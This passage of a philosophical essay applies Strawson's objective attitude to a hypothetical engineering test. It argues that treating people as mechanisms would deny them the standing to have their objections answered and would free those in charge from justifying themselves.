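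If everyone accepted the engineer's excuse, people would also lose their standing to have their objections answered. Suppose a colleague had warned the managers not to run the test. If they regarded her as a mechanism, they might treat the warning as a sign of stress and send her home to rest. She would escape blame if the test went wrong, but the managers would not have to answer her objection. Strawson's objective attitude can be kind, and it is sometimes the right one towards a person who is very ill. But if we took it towards everyone, the people in charge could manage the others without ever having to justify themselves.
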